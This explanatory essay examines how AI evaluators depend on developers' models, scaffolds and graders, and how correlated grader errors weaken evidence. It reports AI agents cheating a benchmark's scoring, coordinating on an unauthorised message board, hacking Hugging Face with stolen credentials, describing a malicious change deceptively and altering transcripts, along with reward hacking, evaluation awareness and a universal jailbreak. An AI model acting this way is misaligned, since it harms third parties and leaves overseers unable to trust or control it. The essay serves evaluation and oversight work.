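# AI evaluators' dependence on developers' models, scaffolds and interpretability tools

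## What an AI evaluation is made of and who supplies each part

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations give the model a fixed list of questions with known answers. Others have it work for hours in a simulated computer network, or have experts try to get it to do something its developer has forbidden. The companies that train and release the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (the developers), run many of these tests themselves. Since about 2023, a small number of government institutes and outside organisations (the evaluators) have run them too, on the theory that a company should not be the only judge of its own product.

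AI evaluators rarely supply every part of a test themselves, and the developer under scrutiny often supplies several. How much that weakens the result depends on which parts the developer supplied and what the evaluator did to check them.

### The evaluators

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests whether models could help people misuse chemistry, biology or computer networks, how models affect individuals and society, and how well they act on their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models and writes guidance, including draft practices for automated benchmark tests that NIST has released for public comment. Both countries belong to NAAIMES (2026), a ten-member international network that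 publishes advice for third-party evaluators.

Outside government, the nonprofit METR measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, works on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert the people using it.

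### One test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help. The evaluator first needs the model itself (the target model), which only the developer can supply before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what testers usually get. They receive early checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model before release, and testers in biology and cybersecurity also receive versions with and without safety mitigations. They need the reduced-safeguard version because a refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether the model could have written one. The score will be too low if the snapshot is weaker than the eventual product, or if the reduced-safeguard version still performs below its ability. The evaluator can look for refusals, but it usually has to rely on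 the developer's statement that the snapshot matches the product. A statement that an evaluator reports but could not check is an attestation.

Evaluators often write their own tasks, and they have good reason to keep them private, because a model that saw the answers in training will look more capable than it is. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, shares one set of its tasks with nobody and compares scores on that set with scores on the rest. Sometimes the developer supplies the material. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how UK AISI's experts attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 using malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got forbidden answers across those requests. The fact that OpenAI supplied the requests does little to weaken that finding, because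 a safeguard that fails on the developer's own examples has failed. If the experts had found no jailbreak, readers would need to know which requests OpenAI had left out.

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions (benchmark operators also call this a harness). An evaluator may build its own scaffold, use an open one such as those that run on UK AISI's Inspect framework, or use the developer's. The choice affects the score. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attackers, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work as a run grows long. A scaffold without compaction makes the model look weaker than a real user would find it. OpenAI now asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to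 run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so evaluators can read the code they are running, but the baseline still relies on software made by the company being tested.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the full extent of an ability, through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. A larger budget alone can make a big difference. When UK AISI raised the limit in a cyber range test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have published a correct number that readers could easily mistake for the model's limit. Evaluators do this work, but developers have much of the know-how, and OpenAI sends evaluators specific guidance on it. Such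 guidance is hard to refuse because nobody knows a model's quirks better than the people who trained it. But the developer also has an interest in the score, and may want its model to look capable in one report and harmless in another.

A grader then decides whether the model succeeded. If the task is a break-in, the grader can be a short program that checks whether the model retrieved a hidden file. For vaguer questions, such as whether the model deceived its user, the grader is often another language model, and the strongest models come from the same few developers whose systems are being tested. Some simulated tests use models for more than grading. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, also uses an auditor model to play the user and the environment around the target model.

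Even a simple scoring program can be badly wrong. METR's first-pass scores for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and threw out those the model had earned through reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. METR needed people to examine the runs to catch this error, regardless of its funding or freedom to publish.

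Evaluators examine the runs by reading transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. For example, when Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, it gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate thinking. In 52% of the samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, against 0% in comparison samples. Because of this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, the scores don't establish whether the model would behave as well when it suspected nothing. Apollo could detect the suspicion only because OpenAI gave it the traces.

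Large tests produce more transcripts than a team can read, so an evaluator may use an analysis agent, a model that reads the transcripts and reports what they contain. If the agent misses a kind of misbehaviour, the team may never know to look for it.

A few tests also examine the model's internals. These require white-box access, which means access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For a closed model, only the developer can grant this access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator who fully controls a test's design but sees only inputs and outputs still cannot rigorously examine many properties that matter for safety. The interpretability tools that make activations understandable to people often come from developers too. A tool that cannot detect deception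 will show none, and a careless reader could mistake that result for evidence that the model is not deceptive.

The last part is the published report. OpenAI has helpfully published excerpts from its contracts, one of which allows an outside tester to publish research only after submitting it "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy, and it lists METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular among those who have published after such a review. The contract's wording is broader than that purpose because it counts work produced with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Selective publication would bias the public record even if every test were flawless.

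### Money, editing and instruments

Calling an evaluator independent can mean different things. Financial independence means that the developer cannot use the evaluator's income to reward or punish it. Editorial independence means that the evaluator chooses its methods, reaches its own conclusions and publishes them without the developer's permission. Independence of instruments is the degree to which two ways of measuring something would fail for different reasons. An evaluator whose grader shares the target model's blind spots has very little independence of this kind.

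Most of the argument so far has been about money and editing, and with reason. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and observe cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs. They also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating ones the company picked, which is closer to the question of equipment. Their four assurance levels also run from heavy reliance on what the company provides to an audit that could rule out serious deception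 by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

An evaluator can be financially and editorially independent of developers and still publish a wrong result. A hypothetical charity takes no money from developers and publishes what it likes. It collects 1,000 transcripts of a model doing office work, and in 50 of them the model deletes files without permission. The charity grades the transcripts with another model from the same developer, which has learned from similar training to treat such deletions as helpful and flags only 10 of the 50. The charity therefore reports a violation rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%, and a full list of its donors would not help anyone find the error.

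METR shows that an evaluator can be more independent of developers in its funding and editorial control than in its equipment. It is funded mainly by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of employees at frontier AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a process with "more editorial independence" than earlier engagements had allowed. Yet METR also discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from developers in its evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens do not make a result wrong, but part of METR's equipment depends on them, and developers could stop providing them. Adan and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls and credits from a provider as one it controls only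 partly.

Conversely, a tester with excellent instruments, including private tasks, its own scaffold and human graders, could still be required by a contract like OpenAI's to get written approval before publishing anything.

In Adan and colleagues' study of twelve African evaluation projects, control over design without control over resources never produced more than partial independence. The study counts safety from losing one's infrastructure as part of independence, so some of this finding follows from the definitions, and I would not rely on it too heavily.

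### What the AEF-1 standard asks for

AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that came out in late 2025, is the closest thing the field has to a common rulebook. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes it as covering independence, access and transparency, and says METR staff contributed to it. The standard belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. The research nonprofit Transluce hosted the forum's public launch in San Diego, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

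According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 sets open-ended queries to the model as the minimum level of access and treats access to internals as the ideal. Evaluators should also have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, follows it by requesting model snapshots without safety filters or safety training, disclosing which versions it received, and stating in its public report if the access fell short.

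SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no payment, and it discloses which. It accepts no funding that depends on the results and allows no developer organisational or financial control over its work. SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and write-up. Developers see the report before publication and can flag confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

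AEF-1 addresses borrowed tools only through disclosure. SecureBio reports which evaluations it ran and "with which frameworks, agent scaffolds, tools, and other settings". Neither its account of AEF-1 nor the summary by Adan and colleagues mentions a requirement to say who made a tool, to check a grader against human judgement, or to repeat the scoring with another company's model. On that reading, the charity with the faulty grader could fully comply with the standard as long as it named the grader.

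Disclosing a grader's origin would still be useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside companies, presents disclosure of conflicts of interest as a way to make bias more visible and easier to manage. The same applies to a grader. A reader who knows its origin can ask for a second opinion, though usually only the evaluator can get one, because the evaluator holds the transcripts. *Audit Cards* (2025), a reporting template for AI audits, has fields for conflicts of interest, pay, access and available resources, along with a description of the test set-up, where a borrowed grader would naturally appear.

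Lawmakers have begun to write evaluators' independence into law. Kalkar and colleagues report that California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented evaluation methods. Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The European Commission invited experts to a 2026 workshop on the independence and qualification standards that external evaluators should meet under the AI Act. The officials who apply these rules will have to decide whether an evaluator that grades a company's model with that company's tools qualifies as independent.

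## When agreement between two instruments counts as independent evidence

An evaluator who doubts a grader can check it against a second one. Agreement between the two often justifies more confidence, but it adds nothing if both graders would have made the same mistake. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to tell these situations apart, mostly using examples from microscopy, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI evaluation.

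### The argument from agreement

Robustness reasoning is the inference that a result is real because different instruments agree on it. The classic account is Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). Soler, Trizio and colleagues reprint the essay in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012) and note that journal reviewers often hold back a paper until its authors reach the same result a second way.

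Wimsatt describes a four-step procedure. Researchers collect several independent ways of measuring or deriving something, look for what stays the same across them, work out how widely the agreement holds and what it depends on, and explain any cases where it fails. The value of the procedure depends almost entirely on whether the methods are independent.

If each of m methods fails independently with probability p, all of them fail together with probability p^m. At a 20% error rate, two methods both fail 4% of the time and three all fail 0.8% of the time. Wimsatt contrasts this with a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to hold. A chain of m steps holds with probability (1 − p)^m, which shrinks as the chain grows. A single AI evaluation is such a chain, since the model snapshot, the scaffold, the elicitation, the choice of transcripts and the grader all have to be right. If each of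 those five steps holds 95% of the time, the whole test holds only about 77% of the time. A second test helps only with errors in the steps it doesn't share with the first.

The best-known example comes from Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983). As Stegenga retells it in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), biologists who see the same structure in a cell through different types of microscope have more reason to believe that the structure is real. Light and electron microscopes rely on different physics, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate defects in the two produced the same image. The argument works only if the defects are separate. If the sample itself is damaged, both microscopes will show the same damage.

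The sociologist Harry Collins raised a more basic worry, which he called the experimenters' regress. Experimenters judge whether an instrument works by whether it gives the correct result, but they need a working instrument to find out what the correct result is. An AI evaluator faces this problem if its only reason to trust a deception detector is that the detector doesn't flag models the evaluator already believes to be honest. Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, replies that experimenters can break the circle by using several techniques that depend on different theories. She concedes that nobody can interpret raw data without some theory. But if two techniques rely on different sets of assumptions, their agreement doesn't depend on either set alone. Culp thinks this can make a result independent even of assumptions that an entire scientific community shares. By the same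 reasoning, using two techniques that rest on the same assumption offers no protection if that assumption is false.

### What two clean verdicts are worth

Two instruments are conditionally independent if, once we know the truth about the thing they measure, the result of one tells us nothing more about the result of the other. For two verdicts A and B and a hypothesis H, this means

Pr(A and B | H) = Pr(A | H) × Pr(B | H)

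where the vertical bar means "given that", and the same equation must hold when H is false. The phrase "once we know the truth" matters. Two accurate thermometers in one room will agree all day because both respond to the temperature, and there is nothing suspicious about that. The trouble starts when their errors go together.

For example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model sabotages its users' work, and thinks beforehand that 20% of similar models do. A grader that reads the model's transcripts misses 20% of saboteurs and raises a false alarm on 10% of honest models. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are saboteurs and 800 are honest. The grader clears 40 of the saboteurs and 720 of the honest models, so the chance that a cleared model is a saboteur is 40/760, or about 5.3%.

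Now the evaluator adds a second grader with the same error rates. If the errors are conditionally independent, the second grader misses 20% of the remaining 40 saboteurs, which leaves 8, and passes 90% of the 720 honest models, which leaves 648. The chance of sabotage after two clean verdicts is 8/656, or about 1.2%. If the second grader makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 760 models, so its verdict adds no evidence and the chance stays at 5.3%.

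Many real pairs will fall in between. If two graders each miss with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of r, then both miss with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 24 of the 200 saboteurs pass both graders. Both graders pass an honest model with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, so 684 of the 800 honest models pass. The chance that a model passed by both graders is a saboteur is then 24/708, or about 3.4%.

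| Evidence | Saboteurs still in | Honest models still in | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One clean verdict | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Two clean verdicts, independent errors | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| Two clean verdicts, errors correlated at 0.5 | 24 | 684 | 3.4% |
| Two clean verdicts, wholly shared errors | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

So a partly dependent grader is still worth having, but an evaluator who treats it as independent would report a risk of 1.2% when the true figure is nearly three times as high. A later section addresses the empirical question of how strongly the errors of real language models correlate.

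Adding graders from the same model family does not remove the blind spots they share. If ten graders each missed 20% of saboteurs independently, all ten would miss the same saboteur about once in ten million times. But if 5% of saboteurs use a method that no model in the family recognises, at least 5% will go undetected however many graders from that family are used.

Shared errors also make agreement between two flags look like stronger evidence than it is. One flag raises the chance of sabotage from 20% to 67%. A second flag raises it to 94% if the graders' errors are independent, but only to 77% if they correlate at 0.5. This matters less in practice than a shared miss, because people can read the flagged transcripts and throw out the false alarms. They are much less likely to reread thousands of transcripts that both graders passed, so a shared miss can go unnoticed indefinitely.

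How often two graders agree doesn't show whether their errors are independent. Even when errors are independent, a first clean verdict in the example raises the chance of a second from 76% to 86%, because a clean verdict is evidence that the model is honest. Two excellent graders would almost always agree. To measure shared errors, the evaluator needs cases where it already knows the truth, such as transcripts in which somebody planted sabotage. It can then count how often both graders miss the same sabotage.

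### How independence fails unnoticed

Wimsatt warned about "illusory robustness", agreement between methods that people wrongly took to be independent. His main case concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. By 1978 biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that group selection should rarely matter. Then Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction.

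Wade re-examined the twelve models and found five recurring simplifying assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption was unrealistic and biased the models against group selection. For instance, one let groups differ in how long they survived but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction have a far greater effect on selection.

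Some of the biologists behind these models were sympathetic to group selection, so a wish to disprove it can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames shared habits of simplification. An AI evaluator with no ties to any developer could come to share others' errors in much the same way, by starting from the same model, dataset or picture of what misbehaviour looks like.

Stegenga gives another example, from a case study by Nicolas Rasmussen. Several methods of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope all showed a structure called the mesosome, which biologists now regard as an artifact. Culp and others dispute Rasmussen's reading of the case. Stegenga also cites the philosopher William Bechtel's point that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, so some of the agreement between them is by design. An evaluator does the same when it tunes a cheap grader until its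 verdicts match those of an expensive one. The tuning reproduces the expensive grader's errors as well as its correct verdicts, so later agreement between the two mostly shows that the tuning worked.

Even graders with nothing in common can share errors, because some cases are harder than others. If 100 of the 200 saboteurs are crude and 100 are subtle, two unrelated graders might each miss 2% of the crude ones and 38% of the subtle ones, which gives the same 20% average. Within each group, their errors are independent. Both graders will still miss about 14 of the subtle saboteurs (38% of 38%) and almost none of the crude ones, so 14 or 15 saboteurs get two clean verdicts, instead of the 8 expected from multiplying the average miss rates. The chance of sabotage after two clean verdicts is then about 2.2%, nearly double the 1.2% in the table. An evaluator that knows only the average miss rate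 cannot predict this increase. It would have to measure the miss rate separately on hard cases, which someone would first have to create.

### When instruments disagree

Stegenga mainly objects that robustness reasoning helps only when the evidence agrees, and that in real science it usually doesn't. He distinguishes inconsistent evidence, where one method supports a hypothesis and another contradicts it, from incongruous evidence, where the methods produce such different kinds of results that nobody can tell whether they agree without further assumptions.

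Stegenga's example is influenza. Clinicians who had watched many outbreaks tended to believe that the virus spreads by contact. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could spread through the air, and cited mathematical models, animal studies and a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others. Health officials had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. British guidance appealed to the "balance of evidence" without specifying how to weigh the evidence, and Stegenga argues that scientists have no principled method for doing so. He concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several methods caused the problem.

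AI evaluations produce a lot of incongruous evidence. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, for example, the high scores and the signs of suspicion in the reasoning traces don't contradict each other, but combining them into one probability requires an assumption about how suspicion affects behaviour.

Still, "worse than useless" seems too strong. Wimsatt points out that a mismatch can be a great opportunity for discovery. If two instruments really are measuring the same thing and give different answers, something about the instruments must explain the difference, and researchers who find it will understand both the instruments and the object better. In METR's review of GPT-5.4, for example, the reward hacking came to light where the human reviewers disagreed with the scoring program. In the worked example, by contrast, graders with wholly shared errors never disagree, so comparing them provides no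 information.

Wimsatt adds that how much researchers can learn from a mismatch depends on how much they already know about the object and the instruments. An evaluator that built its own grader can inspect it to see why its results differ from those of the developer's grader. If developers supplied both graders as closed products, the evaluator may learn only that they disagree.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

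Varied evidence can confirm a hypothesis less than repeated evidence from one source. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann explored such cases in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). For example, an evaluator might have two untested graders, each with a 25% chance of working perfectly. A broken grader flags 10% of transcripts at random. The evaluator also has two transcripts from one model, which sabotaged the work either in both or in neither, and the prior chance of sabotage is again 20%.

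If one grader reads both transcripts, it flags both with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.2575 for a saboteur and 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 for an honest model, so two flags raise the chance of sabotage to about 90%. If two graders read one transcript each, both flag with probability (0.25 + 0.075)² = 0.1056 for a saboteur and 0.075² = 0.0056 for an honest model, so two flags raise the chance of sabotage to only about 82%. A broken grader would flag two transcripts just 1% of the time, so two flags from one grader are much better evidence that it works than one flag each from two graders is that either of them works.

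This assumes that broken graders fail at random. Wimsatt observes that rules of thumb fail systematically, and a language model that misjudges one transcript may well misjudge the next one like it. If a broken grader instead has a 10% chance of having a fixed habit of flagging everything this model writes, two flags from one grader raise the chance of sabotage only to 52%. One flag from each of two graders with unrelated habits still raises it to 82%, so using different graders again gives stronger evidence.

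In the version with random failures, the second flag was useful because it nearly ruled out the most likely way of being wrong. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) builds a general account on this idea. He argues that probabilistic independence, in any of its usual forms, fails to describe the evidence that scientists find convincing. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals, and they all moved. Later physicists changed the container, the liquid and the lighting, and the particles kept moving. Almost 80 years after Brown's observation, Albert Einstein explained the motion by the agitation of molecules in the liquid, and Jean Perrin argued from all these experiments that no other kind of cause could explain it.

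Brown's experiments were far from independent. Two of them might differ only in the powder, so a flaw in how he suspended the particles would have spoiled both. They also weren't conditionally independent. If the molecular explanation were false and a vital force in living matter caused the motion, seeing one kind of pollen move would make it much more likely that another kind would too. But each experiment ruled out a rival explanation. The other pollens showed that the motion didn't come from the peculiar shape of the first grains, and powdered stone from the Sphinx ruled out the vital force.

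Schupbach says that a new method discriminates between two explanations if the favoured one would lead us to expect the result and the rival would lead us to expect its absence. Getting the result then rules out the rival, and this supports the favoured explanation more if the rival was initially plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well. The same procedure can also discredit a result. Schupbach notes that scientists abandoned the mesosome when experiments showed that its presence depended on how they had prepared the sample.

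In the worked example, 720 honest models and 40 saboteurs remain after one clean verdict. Suppose 30 of those saboteurs passed because the grader, like the hypothetical charity's grader in the previous section, learned in training to treat unauthorised file deletions as helpful, and the other 10 passed by chance. A second grader from the same family passes all 30, along with 2 of the other 10. Even if it flags none of the honest models, the chance that a model passing both graders is a saboteur falls only to 32/752, or 4.3%.

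A crude program that compares the list of files before and after the task could replace the second grader. It catches the 30 deleters, misses the other 10 and never flags an honest model. If it also finds nothing, the chance of sabotage falls to 10/730, or 1.4%. The program is far worse than the grader as a general detector of sabotage, because the grader can recognise other kinds. It is still the better second instrument here because it rules out file deletion, which the first clean verdict did not.

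This approach works only against rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Physicists had most of a century to come up with alternative explanations of Brownian motion, while an evaluator may have a few weeks before a model's release. Two instruments built very differently give some protection against errors nobody has thought of, so independence is still worth seeking even where it falls short of the formal definition.

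### The shared-cause test

To test whether any two AI auditing instruments agree independently, the evaluator names a shared cause that could make both wrong, then asks which other instrument would expose it. Four causes are worth checking every time.

| Shared cause | How both instruments could go wrong | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Graders from two companies learned from similar text that a certain kind of corner-cutting is normal | People who read a random sample of the transcripts that both graders passed |
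| Model family | Two graders descend from one base model and have the same blind spot | A program that checks the outcome, or a grader from another family that has caught planted examples |
| Scaffold | Two tests give the model the same poor tools, and both make it look incapable | The same tasks in a different scaffold with better tools |
| Selection of records | Two careful reviewers read the same transcripts, and the worst runs are missing from the set | A random draw from the complete logs |

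The remedy has to match what the two instruments share. Using a different model is reasonable when they share a model family, but it helps little when they share a selection of records, because no grader can find sabotage in a transcript it never receives. Similarly, if UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards had failed, one expert writing new requests would have been more useful than a second team working from OpenAI's list.

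An evaluator should also run the test on the proposed remedy. If a flaw in code is subtle, human readers may miss it for the same reason the graders did, because it is hard to see. The evaluator then needs a method that makes the flaw easier to detect, such as running the code on inputs that would trigger it.

Sometimes only the developer can supply the instrument that would expose the error, for example when only it has the complete logs. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should treat the two agreeing verdicts as little more evidence than one, and should name in its report the shared cause it couldn't rule out.

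## METR and Redwood's use of an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents behaved and why. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with records that OpenAI had collected. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the attacking agents, for most of the reading.

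The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an unauthorised message board, mostly to find ways of cheating the scoring program. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the attack grew out of this search for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on Sol.

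### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

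The agreement's exclusions prevented the investigators from assessing, for example, how OpenAI had handled a security alert during the period under investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert on 27 June led its staff to the ExploitGym agents and an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

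OpenAI (2026) called the work a "third-party assessment" when announcing it in July, but an "independent investigation" by the time the report came out on 26 August. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report contained over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these into the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This assurance is useful because the investigators had seen the full version. SecureBio gives the same kind of assurance about its own redactions.

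OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their substantive claims, but such a worry can soften a report's emphasis and tone without making any of its claims false.

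### What OpenAI supplied and what it withheld

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators worked out that the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

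The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run Sol. At first, Sol's cyber filters interfered with the work because the transcripts contain a lot of hacking. OpenAI then let the investigators use Sol without those filters, which they call "crucial for our work". OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. A developer could obstruct such an investigation by keeping the filters on and refusing to raise the rate limit.

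The most important thing OpenAI withheld was the internal model behind 95% of the agents. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. With access, the investigators could have rerun the model in the same situation with one detail changed, for example giving it only tasks it could solve. Instead, they studied the transcripts to determine the benchmark's role. They make a plausible case that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but they couldn't test whether the agents would have behaved better without impossible tasks.

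The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's logs. They had to request data and rely on OpenAI's account of how it had collected the data, so several points in the report rest on OpenAI's attestations. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that the investigators were missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July, though they saw only one transcript from that period. OpenAI says it wiped the earlier messages when it replaced the compromised system on 6 July.

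### How later datasets changed the report

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts and a reconstruction of part of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and, late on the final day, the full copy of the board. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a way to collect data that would show whether they were missing anything. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time, and chose to go ahead with the existing data and a clear statement of the data's limits.

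On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete the existing data was. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then tried about 300 other messages concerning the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, and this search had missed most of the agents' work.

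OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by a simple text search for the board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. If the true share were 95%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one untraced message about 4% of the time. The sample therefore supports a figure above 95%, though "well over" is slightly too strong. Many transcripts had gaps, so the dataset captured only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

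After the second visit, the investigators still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, meant a stage in a joint project. The larger dataset showed that it usually referred to a single agent, which had been assigning work to others on a large scale, and that agents had altered some of the transcripts. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, the published report would have missed both findings, however carefully they had read the first 285 or so transcripts.

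### Why people could not read the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues say it would have been "completely infeasible" to do a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. A rough calculation supports this. They say the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even at an average of 2 million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need around 65 years of working days to read them all. One transcript of that length would take more than 12 days, twice as long as the investigators spent on the premises.

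The investigators used Sol in layers. In the main sweeps, Sol read every section of every transcript and listed the entries that best showed a particular behaviour, such as trying to deceive people. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked through some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps on the full dataset and many smaller analyses. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from some sweeps.

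People mostly joined this process at the end. They read many messages directly, but an analysis agent had usually pointed out the parts of transcripts they read. This kind of reading catches Sol's false alarms but few of its misses.

### The three weaknesses

The first weakness is that Sol made mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect there are other errors they haven't caught. Better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

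Second, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change an innocuous, inaccurate description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators call its analysis "substantially misleading".

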